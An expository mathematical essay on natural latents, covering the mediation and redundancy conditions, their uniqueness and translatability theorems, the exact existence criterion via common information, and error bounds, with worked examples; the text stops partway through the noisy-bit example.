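# When natural latents exist, and how stochastic and deterministic natural latents are related

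## Natural latents and the theorems that make them unique

A natural latent is a variable that accounts for all the statistical dependence between two parts of a system and that an observer can determine from either part alone. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Measuring the temperature of one small chunk of the gas reveals the temperature of every other chunk. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motion of the molecules in one chunk gives no further information about the motion of molecules in a distant chunk.

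Interest in such variables comes from an old puzzle about concepts. Two observers can agree on every prediction and still use quite different internal variables to make them, a point the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask under what conditions one observer can guarantee that her concepts translate into the other's. Examples of such observers include people from different cultures, humans and AI systems, and physicists before and after a change of theory. Their answer, in outline, is that natural latents always translate and no other variables are guaranteed to. Any two natural latents over the same parts of the world are also the same variable with different labels.

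All of this applies only when a natural latent exists. Many systems have none, not even to a good approximation, and how much the theorems matter depends heavily on how common such systems are. The definition also has a deterministic and a stochastic version, with different guarantees. A machine-checked proof connected the two versions only in August 2026.

### Observables, latents and bits

The two agents, Alice and Bob, predict the same two random variables, X₁ and X₂, called the *observables*, which for simplicity take finitely many values. These could be the states of two chunks of gas, or the states of a machine today and tomorrow. Alice and Bob agree on the joint distribution P(X₁, X₂) and on where one observable ends and the other begins, but they may disagree about anything else.

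A *latent*, written Λ, is any random variable defined jointly with the observables. Since both agents accept the same P(X₁, X₂), choosing a latent only means choosing the rule P(Λ | X₁, X₂), which gives the probability of each value of Λ for each pair of observed values. An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, treats this rule as the definition of the latent. Λ need not be computable from the observables. For a die of unknown bias, the bias is a latent over the rolls, and the rule is the posterior distribution of the bias given the rolls.

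A small example introduces the measures of information. Someone tosses a fair coin and writes the result, S, on two cards. She then tosses again for each card separately and adds the new result, A on the first card and B on the second. The first card now contains X₁ = (S, A) and the second contains X₂ = (S, B).

The *entropy* H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y) is the average number of bits needed to specify Y. Each card has an entropy of 2 bits. The *conditional entropy* H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning Z. Here H(X₁|X₂) = 1, because the second card reveals S but not A. The *mutual information* I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y. It is symmetric in Y and Z, and for the cards it is 1 bit.

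*Conditional mutual information*, I(Y;Z|W) = H(Y|W) − H(Y|Z,W), measures how much learning Z reduces uncertainty about Y when W is already known. It is never negative and equals zero exactly when Y and Z are independent given W. For the cards, I(X₁;X₂|S) = 0, so someone who knows S learns nothing about one card from the other.

The last measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y)/Q(y)]. It is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes drawn from P with a code designed for Q, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Mutual information is the special case in which P is the joint distribution of two variables and Q is the product of their separate distributions. In the card example, only 8 of the 16 pairs can occur, each with probability 1/8, whereas each of the 16 would have probability 1/16 if the cards were independent. The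 ratio P/Q is 2 for every pair that occurs, so the divergence is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which equals I(X₁;X₂).

### Mediation and redundancy

The *mediation error* of a latent Λ is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the dependence that remains between the observables X₁ and X₂ given the latent. A latent with zero mediation error is a *mediator*. For example, the bias of a die is a mediator between any two batches of rolls, because the rolls are independent given the bias.

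Wentworth and Lorell write their conditions as diagrams. A diagram of this kind (a Bayesian network) has an arrow into each variable from the variables on which it directly depends, and it stands for one way of factoring the joint distribution. The error of a diagram is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the factored one. The mediation diagram has arrows from Λ to X₁ and from Λ to X₂, so its factorisation is P(Λ) P(X₁|Λ) P(X₂|Λ). Writing E for the average over the true distribution, the error is

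E log₂ [ P(Λ) P(X₁,X₂|Λ) / ( P(Λ) P(X₁|Λ) P(X₂|Λ) ) ] = I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

The factor P(Λ) cancels, and what remains is the conditional mutual information written as a divergence.

Redundancy requires each observable alone to reveal the latent, and it has two forms. The *deterministic redundancy errors* are H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), the uncertainty about the latent that remains once one observable is known. If both are zero, the latent is a *redund*, and there are functions f₁ and f₂ with Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). In a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is nearly a redund over small patches of its frame, since any one patch reveals the colour.

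The diagram for this condition looks odd at first, because Λ occurs in it twice: Λ ← X₁ → Λ. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a post from 2024, suggests thinking of two variables that always have the same value. If X₁ makes those two variables independent, then a person who knows X₁ learns nothing new about Λ from seeing Λ itself, which is possible only if X₁ had already settled its value. The algebra agrees:

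E log₂ [ P(X₁) P(Λ|X₁) / ( P(X₁) P(Λ|X₁) P(Λ|X₁) ) ] = E log₂ [ 1 / P(Λ|X₁) ] = H(Λ|X₁).

In this literature, "approximately determines" therefore means specifically that the conditional entropy is low. When it is low, someone who always guesses the likeliest value is seldom wrong, since their chance of error is at most half the conditional entropy in bits. But they can also be seldom wrong when the entropy is high. For example, a variable that equals 0 with probability 0.99 and otherwise takes one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely values has an entropy of about 10 bits.

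The *stochastic redundancy errors* are I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂). Each measures how much information one observable adds about the latent when the other is already known. When both are zero, either observable alone gives as much information about Λ as the pair does, which may be much less than full knowledge of Λ. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* is built on this condition in the version dated March 2025, and on the deterministic one in the September version. As before, each error can be written as a divergence. For the first, the factorisation is P(X₁,X₂) P(Λ|X₁), and the error is E log₂ [ P(Λ|X₁,X₂) / P(Λ|X₁) ], which is I(Λ;X₂|X₁).

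A single term separates the two forms:

H(Λ|X₁) = I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + H(Λ|X₁,X₂).

The last term is the randomness that remains in the latent once all the observables are known. So the deterministic errors are never smaller than the stochastic ones, and they are equal when Λ is a function of the observables.

A *deterministic natural latent* has a small mediation error and small deterministic redundancy errors. The symbol Γ stands for one that is an exact function of the observables. A *stochastic natural latent* has a small mediation error and small stochastic redundancy errors, and it may contain noise unrelated to the observables. The *total error* is the sum of the mediation error and the two redundancy errors, in bits. No threshold separates small from large, so one has to compare the total with those of the *trivial latents*, which exist for every distribution. These are the constant latent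 and the copies of X₁ and X₂. The errors for the two cards, in bits, are as follows.

| Latent | Mediation error | Deterministic redundancy errors | Stochastic redundancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| A copy of X₁, that is (S, A) | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| S | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| S together with R, an unrelated coin toss | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

The constant is a redund but does not mediate. The copy of X₁ mediates but is not a redund, because the second card contains no information about A. Only S passes every test. The candidate in the bottom row passes the stochastic test but fails the deterministic one, and cases like it account for the whole difference between the two guarantees.

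With more than two observables, the versions also differ in how they define redundancy. In the March version, a latent is redundant if dropping any one observable loses no information about the latent. In the September version, each observable alone must give all of that information. This difference disappears with two observables, because dropping one leaves only the other.

### A mediator determines a redund

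The central theorem concerns two latents over the same observables. If Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is a redund, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. The approximate version is an inequality, which holds for any two latents at all:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

The usual intuition is that the mediator is a pipe, and everything X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through it. The value of a redund is one of those things, so it must be present in the pipe.

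The proof takes a few lines. Split the uncertainty about Λ′ into a part that X₁ would remove and a part that would survive:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X₁).

Extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so the last term is at most H(Λ′|X₁). For the other term, put X₂ alongside Λ′. The pair shares at least as much with X₁ as Λ′ did alone, and the chain rule for mutual information splits the total:

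I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X₂;X₁|Λ) = I(X₂;X₁|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|X₂,Λ).

The final term is at most H(Λ′|X₂), because the information gained about Λ′ after seeing X₂ can't exceed the uncertainty about Λ′ that remained. Adding the pieces gives the inequality.

Wentworth and Lorell reach the same result with diagrams, using what they call the Dangly Bit Lemma. If X determines Y to within ε bits, then adding an extra copy of Y as a child of X in any diagram increases the diagram's error by at most ε. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* applies the lemma twice to the mediation diagram, adding one copy of Λ′ as a child of X₁ and another as a child of X₂. Dropping the observables then leaves Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, whose error is H(Λ′|Λ).

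Each term on the right side of the inequality involves the observables and only one of the two latents. The bound therefore holds however Λ and Λ′ are related, which is convenient when they belong to different agents whose models don't specify that relation.

Three corollaries follow, and each comes from feeding a natural latent into one slot of the inequality or both.

Suppose Λ is a deterministic natural latent and Λ″ is any other mediator. Since Λ is a redund, Λ″ determines it. So Λ is the smallest mediator, in the sense that every variable that accounts for the dependence between the observables contains all the information in Λ. In the card example, the mediators include S, (S, A), (S, B) and the full contents of both cards, and each of them determines S.

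Since Λ is a mediator, it determines every redund Λ′. So Λ is also the largest redund, the most detailed information that an observer could work out from either observable alone.

If Λ and Λ′ are both natural, each determines the other. In the exact case, their values match one-to-one, so they are the same variable up to relabelling. In the approximate case, each has low entropy given the other, and the inequality bounds that entropy. This uniqueness makes natural latents attractive candidates for shared concepts, because if two agents each find one over the same observables, their latents determine each other, exactly or approximately.

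### Translation between Alice and Bob

The corollaries are stated for variables, but the question that motivates them is about two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice has a latent Λᴬ and Bob has a latent Λᴮ. Both latents are mediators, as one would normally want in a model meant to explain how X₁ and X₂ are related. If Alice does not know which mediator Bob uses, when can she be certain that her latent is a function of his?

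Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain if and only if her latent is natural. The "if" direction follows from the smallest-mediator corollary. Bob's latent is a mediator, so it determines any redund, including Alice's latent.

Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he chooses. Bob could choose Λᴮ = X₁. This is a mediator because X₂ gives no further information about X₁ once X₁ is known, so I(X₁;X₂|X₁) = 0. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose Λᴮ = X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. A latent that is a function of each observable separately is a redund by definition, and Alice's latent is already a mediator, so it is natural.

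The argument still works when the conditions hold only approximately, with little increase in error. If Alice's latent has at most ε bits of entropy given every mediator Bob could use, then the same two choices of mediator show that both of its redundancy errors are at most ε. Conversely, if both redundancy errors are at most ε, Alice's latent has at most 2ε bits of entropy given any exact mediator. If Bob's latent leaves some dependence between the observables unexplained, his mediation error adds to this bound.

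The "only if" direction rests entirely on Bob's freedom to use a copy of one observable as his latent. Many ordinary models do this, so the assumption is less contrived than it may look. For example, if Bob's model has tomorrow's state depend directly on today's, with no separate latent variable, he is using X₁ as his latent. Still, the result covers the worst case. If Alice had reason to think that Bob compresses his latents, or that he learned them much as she did, she could hope for translation with something less than a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell make the same reservation when they call their conditions the most general ones "absent further constraints".

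The theorems have practical consequences for communication and science. People who want to communicate can look for parts of the world that have natural latents and attach words to those latents, though they still have to find out which word goes with which latent. If a scientist's theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and a future theory explains all the interactions between those parts, then any natural latent she used will be a function of the new theory's variables.

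### Carol's two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through one numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias Λ, and she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever side came up more often (a tie counts as heads in their calculation). Then she flips it another 1,000 times and notes the median again. The two batches of flips are X₁ and X₂, and the second latent, Λ′, is the median of the first batch.

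The bias is an exact mediator, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median, so H(Λ′|X₁) = 0. The only error is the uncertainty about the first batch's median given the second batch. A short program can sum over all 1,001 × 1,001 possible pairs of head counts, which gives H(Λ′|X₂) ≈ 0.058 bits.

A rough check gives nearly the same number. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03. The median is nearly certain unless the true bias is within that distance of one half, in which case it has about 1 bit of uncertainty. That range covers about 6% of the prior, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

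Wentworth and Lorell state the theorem with one number ε bounding both redundancy errors, so it implies that the coin's bias determines Carol's median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The inequality above tracks the two errors separately, which halves the bound to 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave this improvement as an exercise. A normal approximation puts the actual value of H(Λ′|Λ) near 0.041 bits, so the sharper bound is fairly tight here.

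Carol's median is a redund but not a natural latent, because it fails on mediation. Suppose an observer knows only that heads won the first batch. If she learns that the second batch had 900 heads, she will expect about 900 in the first batch as well, and if it had 550 she will expect about 550. So the batches remain strongly dependent given the median. Again using a normal approximation, the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information. The median accounts for a little over 0.9 of them, and the remaining 2.9 or so are its mediation error. The median is one of many coarse facts about the bias that both batches reveal. The theorem implies that any agent who models the flips with a mediator, such as the bias, could work out the median from that mediator almost without error, but it doesn't require the agent to use the median.

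### What the stochastic version guarantees instead

The stochastic redundancy condition is weaker and leads to a weaker conclusion. By the theorem in the March version, if Λ is a mediator and a latent Λ′ meets the stochastic condition, then Λ′ contains no information about the observables beyond what Λ provides: I(Λ′;X₁,X₂|Λ) = 0. Wentworth and Lorell then call Λ′ a *stochastic function* of Λ, meaning that Λ and independent randomness are enough to generate a variable that relates to the observables just as Λ′ does.

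Even this needs the extra assumption that the two latents are related only through the observables, or I(Λ;Λ′|X₁,X₂) = 0. To see what goes wrong without it in the card example, let R be an unrelated coin toss and let Λ = (S, R), which is a mediator. Let Λ′ be 1 if R and A differ and 0 if they match. Then Λ′ is a fair coin toss independent of both cards, so its stochastic redundancy errors are zero. But someone who knows Λ can combine R with Λ′ to recover A, which is a full bit about the first card that Λ did not provide. Alice can rule out such cases by discarding her original latent and drawing a fresh one from the same rule P(Λ | X₁, X₂), using new random bits. The fresh latent has the same joint distribution with the observables as the old one, and it is related to Bob's latent only through the observables.

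Under that assumption an approximate bound follows, with the same shape as before:

I(Λ′;X₁,X₂|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ′;X₁|X₂).

To see why, we expand I(Λ′;X₂,Λ|X₁) with the chain rule in both orders. One order gives I(Λ′;X₂|X₁) plus a term that is zero by assumption, and the other gives I(Λ′;X₂|X₁,Λ) plus a non-negative term. So I(Λ′;X₂|X₁,Λ) ≤ I(Λ′;X₂|X₁), and the same holds with X₁ and X₂ exchanged. We then write I(Λ′;X₁,X₂|Λ) as I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₂|X₁,Λ) and treat I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) as in the deterministic proof.

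In the deterministic theorem, the left-hand side is H(Λ′|Λ), all the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known. Here it is only the part of that uncertainty that concerns the observables, and the rest can be arbitrarily large.

To see this, take any stochastic natural latent Λ and append an independent coin toss R. Since R is independent of the observables and Λ, the pair (Λ, R) has the same mediation and stochastic redundancy errors as Λ, so it is just as good a stochastic natural latent. Yet Bob, who has never seen R, cannot compute the pair from anything in his model, and his uncertainty about it is one bit higher than his uncertainty about Λ. With a hundred appended tosses, it is a hundred bits higher. *Natural Latents: The Math* gives three different natural latents that contain the same information about 1,000 flips of a biased coin: the bias, the bias together with the roll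 of an unrelated die, and the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on 7 April 2033.

So two stochastic natural latents are guaranteed to be equivalent only for predicting the observables. This guarantee is too weak if a concept is supposed to be something Bob can identify in his own model, since he may be able to match only the part of Alice's concept that concerns the world they both observe. That part is all that matters for prediction, but Alice needs a deterministic natural latent to separate it from the noise.

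An addendum of June 2024 to *Natural Latents: The Math* shows that two natural latents are approximately the same variable if both contain little noise, meaning that the observables together nearly determine each one and H(Λ|X₁,X₂) and H(Λ′|X₁,X₂) are small. This follows from the bound above, because H(Λ′|Λ) exceeds I(Λ′;X₁,X₂|Λ) by at most H(Λ′|X₁,X₂). The harder case is a latent with a lot of noise and small but non-zero errors. The theorem of August 2026 settles whether some deterministic natural latent with comparable errors must exist in that case.

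### Where the theorems assume existence

The inequality for H(Λ′|Λ) can be applied to any pair of observables, because every pair has at least one mediator, a copy of X₁, and at least one redund, a constant. For those two latents, however, it shows only that X₁ determines a constant, which is trivially true.

The corollaries, however, each assume that a natural latent exists. Without one, there is no smallest mediator, meaning a mediator that every other mediator determines. Such a mediator would have to be a function of X₁ and of X₂, which would make it natural. A largest redund can still exist, as *Natural Latents: The Math* points out, but it does not account for all the dependence between the observables. Uniqueness holds vacuously, since there are no two natural latents to differ. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that some distributions have no natural latent, exact or approximate, so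 the assumption does not always hold.

The "if" direction of the translatability theorem assumes that Alice has found a natural latent. The "only if" direction does not, and it becomes a negative result where no natural latent exists. Suppose every mediator available to Alice has a redundancy error above ε. Then whichever one she picks, at least one of Bob's possible choices, X₁ or X₂, leaves more than ε bits of her latent undetermined, so none of her mediators is guaranteed to be translatable at that precision. Alice may still understand a particular Bob who happens to use the same latent, but their shared predictions alone do not guarantee it. The stochastic theorems have the same structure, with information about the observables in place of full determination.

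The *convergence claim* is that a wide range of minds in the same environment come to use approximately the same concepts. This is the much broader thesis that the theorems are meant to support, and it is part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth set out in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The hypothesis also holds that the information about a system which matters far away from it is usually much simpler than the system itself. *Natural Abstractions*, a long summary and critique of Wentworth's research programme, separates the idea that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the idea that a particular piece of mathematics about redundant information describes those abstractions correctly. Either could be true without the other. The convergence claim does not require every mind to have every concept. In a reply beneath *Testing The Natural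 Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth gives the example of a prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island that never forms the concept of snow; he claims that any two minds which do use the concept will not have arbitrarily close yet different versions of it. The link to natural latents is an informal argument from the first two corollaries. A system that must predict one observable from another through a narrow channel has reason to keep the smallest mediator, and a system that must not depend on any single input has reason to track the largest redund. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect many optimised systems to converge on natural latents "when they exist".

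## When an exact natural latent exists

In a table of the card example, each row is a possible content of the first card and each column is a possible content of the second. The pairs that can occur form two separate 2×2 squares, one for each result of the shared toss S, and all four cells in a square have the same probability. Every exact natural latent comes from a table with roughly this shape.

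According to Wentworth and Lorell, an exact natural latent exists if and only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint. Such a constraint is a pair of functions f₁ and f₂ for which f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1. Both directions follow from the definitions, because an exact natural latent is itself the shared value of such a constraint, and any shared value that makes X₁ and X₂ independent is a natural latent.

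This doesn't say which functions to try, and even a small table allows many. Fortunately, only one candidate needs testing.

### Finding the only candidate

Consider a graph with a point for each possible value of X₁ and each possible value of X₂, and a line between x₁ and x₂ whenever P(x₁, x₂) > 0. Two points belong to the same connected component if a path of lines joins them. The rows and columns of one component meet in a *block* of the probability table. Let J be the label of the component that contains the observed pair. Either X₁ or X₂ alone determines J, so J is a redund.

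No redund is more detailed than J. If f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, then f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂) for every pair joined by a line, since otherwise the equality would sometimes fail. The value is therefore the same throughout each component, so every redund is a function of J. Information theorists call J the *common part* of X₁ and X₂.

A natural latent Λ is a redund, so it is a function of J. It is also a mediator, and a mediator determines every redund, so Λ determines J. Any exact natural latent is therefore J up to relabelling. If J is not a mediator, no exact natural latent exists.

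What remains is to check that the observables are independent inside each block:

P(x₁, x₂) · P(block) = P(x₁) · P(x₂)

for every x₁ and x₂ in the component, including pairs with probability zero. With more than two observables, the procedure is the same, except that lines connect values of any two observables that can occur together, and all the observables must be jointly independent inside each component.

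### A table that passes and two ways to fail

The entries below are probabilities in per cent.

| | X₂ = a | X₂ = b | X₂ = c | X₂ = d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 1 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| X₁ = 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| X₁ = 3 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| X₁ = 4 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

From X₁ = 1, the lines lead to a and c, then to X₁ = 3, and no further. So one block has rows 1 and 3 and columns a and c, with a total probability of 0.6. The other has rows 2 and 4 and columns b and d, with a total probability of 0.4. The observables are independent inside a 2×2 block if the products of its two diagonals are equal. Both blocks meet this condition, since 5 × 30 = 15 × 10 in the first and 5 × 15 = 5 × 15 in the second. The block label J is therefore an exact natural latent.

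Its entropy is 0.97 bits, which is also the mutual information of the observables. In general, because J is a function of each observable,

I(X₁;X₂) = H(J) + I(X₁;X₂|J),

and here the last term is zero.

Suppose we change the second block so that (2, b) and (4, d) have 15% each and (2, d) and (4, b) have 5% each. The zeros stay where they were, so J is the same variable as before. But the diagonal products are now 225 and 25, so the observables are dependent within the block. For example, given this block and X₁ = 2, b is three times as likely as d. Within the block, the observables are a symmetric binary pair (a fair bit and a copy flipped with probability 1/4) with 0.19 bits of mutual information. Since the block occurs 40% of the time, J has a mediation error of about 0.075 bits. J was the only candidate, so this table has no exact natural latent.

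A block can also fail because it contains a cell with probability zero. Csirmaz (2023) points out in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* that every failing table has two rows and two columns that cross inside one block, where either three of the four cells are positive and the fourth is zero, or all four are positive and the diagonal products differ. For an example with zero cells, let X₁ be the unknown square of a bishop on an empty chessboard and X₂ its square after one random move. The bishop never leaves its colour, and the common part is exactly that colour. But the bishop can't reach every square of its colour in one move, so X₁ and X₂ remain dependent given the colour.

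### Stochastic latents in the exact case

When the component test finds nothing, there is no exact stochastic natural latent either, even though the stochastic definition allows latents that are not functions of the observables. The proof also shows what exact stochastic natural latents look like when they do exist.

Suppose both stochastic redundancy errors of Λ are zero. Then for every pair that can occur,

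P(Λ | x₁, x₂) = P(Λ | x₁) = P(Λ | x₂).

Two possible cells in the same row therefore give the same distribution for Λ, and so do two possible cells in the same column. Moves along rows and columns connect all the possible cells of a block, so the distribution is the same throughout the block. So Λ depends on the observables only through J, or I(Λ;X₁,X₂|J) = 0. This is called the *double Markov property* because each zero error makes Λ and the observables a Markov chain, once with X₁ in the middle and once with X₂. Ahlswede and Körner (2006) prove it as a step toward another result in *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources*, a manuscript that dates from 1974.

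So far Λ could still be a constant. If Λ is also a mediator, it determines the redund J, so each value λ of Λ occurs in only one block. By the double Markov property, the observables have the same distribution given λ as given the label of its block. They are independent given λ, so they are independent given J, and J is an exact deterministic natural latent.

Anything else in Λ is noise, which gives no information about the observables once J is known. So in the exact case, the two versions of the definition apply to the same distributions, and discarding the noise turns a stochastic natural latent into a deterministic one.

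With small non-zero errors, this proof fails at its first step. Neighbouring cells then give only similar distributions for Λ, and small differences can add up across a large block. In the example of Carol's coin, head counts of 500 and 501 lead to almost the same beliefs about the bias, but counts of 100 and 900 lead to completely different ones, even though they are in the same block. The theorem of August 2026 was needed to connect the two versions in such cases.

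### The importance of zero probabilities

If a table has no zeros, every value of X₁ has a line to every value of X₂. There is then only one component, so J is constant. A constant is a mediator only if X₁ and X₂ are independent, so a distribution with no zero entries has an exact natural latent only in that case, and the latent is constant.

This rules out many ordinary models. Carol considers every bias possible, so every pair of head counts has positive probability, including no heads in the first batch and 1,000 in the second. Noise that can turn any reading into any other, even rarely, also gives every pair of readings positive probability. Wentworth and Lorell therefore use the exact case to build intuition, and say that the interesting natural latents in practice are usually approximate.

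The exact criterion depends on which entries are zero, so a tiny change can reverse the result. In the first table, moving a probability δ from the cell (1, a) to the empty cell (1, b) adds a line from 1 to b. This line merges the two components and makes J constant. The observables are far from independent, so there is no longer an exact natural latent, however small δ is.

The change barely affects the old block label. Let Γ be the block to which the row of X₁ used to belong, and let δ = 0.001. Then H(Γ|X₁) = 0, and H(Γ|X₂) is about 0.009 bits, because an observer who sees b can no longer be quite sure of the row. The mediation error is about 0.002 bits, so the total error of Γ is about 0.011 bits. The best trivial latent, a copy of X₁, has a total error of 0.88 bits. If δ is one in a million, the total error of Γ falls to about 0.00002 bits.

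So we learn very little from a negative result on the component test alone. The test is correctly negative both for a table with a nearly perfect natural latent and for a table without even an approximate one. A positive result is also hard to obtain from data, because no finite number of observations can show that a probability is exactly zero.

### Common information

Information theorists worked out this structure in the 1970s while trying to define how much information two variables have in common. Gács and Körner (1973), in *Common information is far less than mutual information*, considered repeated independent draws of a pair (X₁, X₂). Suppose Alice sees only the X₁ values and Bob only the X₂ values. Without communicating, each computes a string of bits, and they want the two strings to agree almost always. They can achieve H(J) bits per draw, the entropy of the common part. They gain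 nothing by working with long sequences and tolerating rare mistakes. If the table has no zeros, the rate is zero, even if X₁ and X₂ are equal 99% of the time.

The theorem does not apply to Carol's coin, where two observers with a thousand flips each can nearly always agree on the median. All of the coin's flips share one bias, so they are not independent draws of a pair. The theorem would apply if Alice and Bob each saw one flip from each of a thousand different coins with independent biases. As the number of coins grew, the number of bits per coin on which they could reliably agree would shrink to zero.

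Aaron Wyner proposed a different measure in 1975, which starts from mediators. It is the smallest amount of information about the observables that an exact mediator can contain, or the minimum of I(Λ;X₁,X₂) over all Λ with I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0. Writing C for this quantity, we have

H(J) ≤ I(X₁;X₂) ≤ C.

The first inequality follows from the split of mutual information given earlier. The second holds because everything X₂ reveals about X₁ passes through the mediator. For the first table, all three quantities are 0.97 bits. For the table with the altered block, they are about 0.97, 1.05 and 1.21 bits.

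Each gap is itself an error of a natural latent. Every redund is a function of J, so I(X₁;X₂) − H(J) is the smallest mediation error that an exact redund can have. On the other side, any exact mediator satisfies

I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) = I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁),

so C − I(X₁;X₂) is the smallest sum of stochastic redundancy errors that an exact mediator can have. In the altered table the first gap is about 0.075 bits and the second about 0.17, so someone who must accept some error there does better to insist on exact redundancy than on exact mediation.

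Ahlswede and Körner proved that if either gap is zero, so is the other, which they found "somewhat surprising". If Wyner's quantity equals the mutual information, the equation above implies that some mediator has no stochastic redundancy errors, and the double Markov property then implies that the other gap is also zero. An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if common information, on either definition, equals mutual information.

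Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2014), in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives*, list these equivalent conditions in a single lemma. One is that an exact stochastic natural latent exists, though they don't use that name, and another is that the common part is a mediator. So the exact equivalence of the stochastic and deterministic versions was known well before anyone wrote about natural latents. The paper is about cryptography. Suppose two people want to generate X₁ and X₂ by talking openly, so that each ends up with one of the values and learns no more about the other than their own value reveals. They can do this exactly when the distribution has this form, by choosing the block label together and then each privately drawing a value from that block.

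Wang and colleagues also note that Wyner's quantity changes continuously with the distribution, whereas the Gács–Körner quantity does not. In the δ example, H(J) drops from 0.97 bits to zero as soon as δ is positive. Wyner's C and the mutual information barely change, so the gap between them stays small. An exact mediator with small stochastic redundancy errors therefore still exists, even though every exact redund is now a constant.

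If a fixed distribution has no exact natural latent, then no series of latents, however complicated, has total error approaching zero. Csirmaz shows that a latent never needs more than |X₁|·|X₂| + 3 values to achieve a given combination of mediation error and stochastic redundancy errors, where |X₁| and |X₂| are the numbers of values of the observables. The set of achievable combinations is therefore closed, so if it doesn't contain zero, it stays some positive distance away.

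His proof also gives a way to put a number on that distance. For any two variables U and V defined jointly with the observables, the total stochastic error of every latent is at least

I(X₁;X₂) − I(X₁;X₂|U) − I(X₁;X₂|V) − I(U;V).

If any one choice of U and V makes this expression positive, its value is a lower bound on the total error of every latent. In the simplest block with a hole, the pairs (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1) are equally likely and (2, 2) never occurs. Suppose U and V are copies of X₁ and X₂ 96% of the time, and both equal 2 otherwise. The expression is then about 0.019 bits, so no latent for this distribution has a smaller total error. The constant latent has an error of 0.25 bits, so the minimum is between about 0.019 and 0.25 bits.

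## Distributions without a good natural latent

Every distribution has an approximate natural latent if we permit a large enough error, because the trivial latents are always available. The error required depends on the distribution.

### The errors of a constant and a copy

A constant is an exact redund but explains none of the dependence between the observables, so its only error is a mediation error of I(X₁;X₂).

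A copy of X₁ is an exact mediator, and its only error is H(X₁|X₂), the number of bits of uncertainty about X₁ that remain given X₂. Likewise, the only error of a copy of X₂ is H(X₂|X₁). All three latents are functions of the observables, so their errors are the same for the deterministic and stochastic versions.

Whatever the distribution, then, some latent has a total error of

min[I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂), H(X₂|X₁)].

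Alfred and Jeremy's post *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* states this bound for the largest error, which is equivalent because each trivial latent has at most one nonzero error. The three quantities in the bracket add up to the joint entropy H(X₁,X₂), so the bound is at most a third of that entropy.

When the bound is small, a trivial latent is enough. If the observables are nearly independent, they share almost no information for a latent to explain. If X₁ is the text of a page and X₂ is a sharp photograph of the page, then H(X₁|X₂) is close to zero, and the text itself is a good natural latent. The hard cases are those where the observables share a lot of information and each also contains a lot that the other lacks. In these cases, a proposed latent is of interest only if its total error is clearly below the bound.

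### A bit and its noisy copy

The smallest hard case is the symmetric binary pair, in which X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy that noise flips with probability q. We can take q to be between 0 and 1/2. The uncertainty about either bit given the other is the binary entropy

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂(1−q),

and the bits share I(X₁;X₂) = 1 − h(q).

A copy has an error of only 0.08 bits at q = 0.01, and a constant has an error of 0.03 bits at q = 0.4. As q increases between these values, h(q) rises and 1 − h(q) falls, and they cross near q = 0.11. There the two bits share half a bit of information, each has half a bit that the other lacks, and all three trivial latents have an error of about 0.5 bits.

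No other function of the pair does better. The four cells of the probability table form a ring in which neighbours share a row or a column: (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0) and back to (0,0). A function Γ assigns a value to each cell. If the two cells of a row have different values, an observer who sees only X₁ does not know which value occurred. The cells have probabilities 1−q and q within the row, so her uncertainty is h(q). The row has probability 1/2, so the pair adds h(q)/2 to the sum of the redundancy errors. The same holds for columns, with an observer who sees only X₂.

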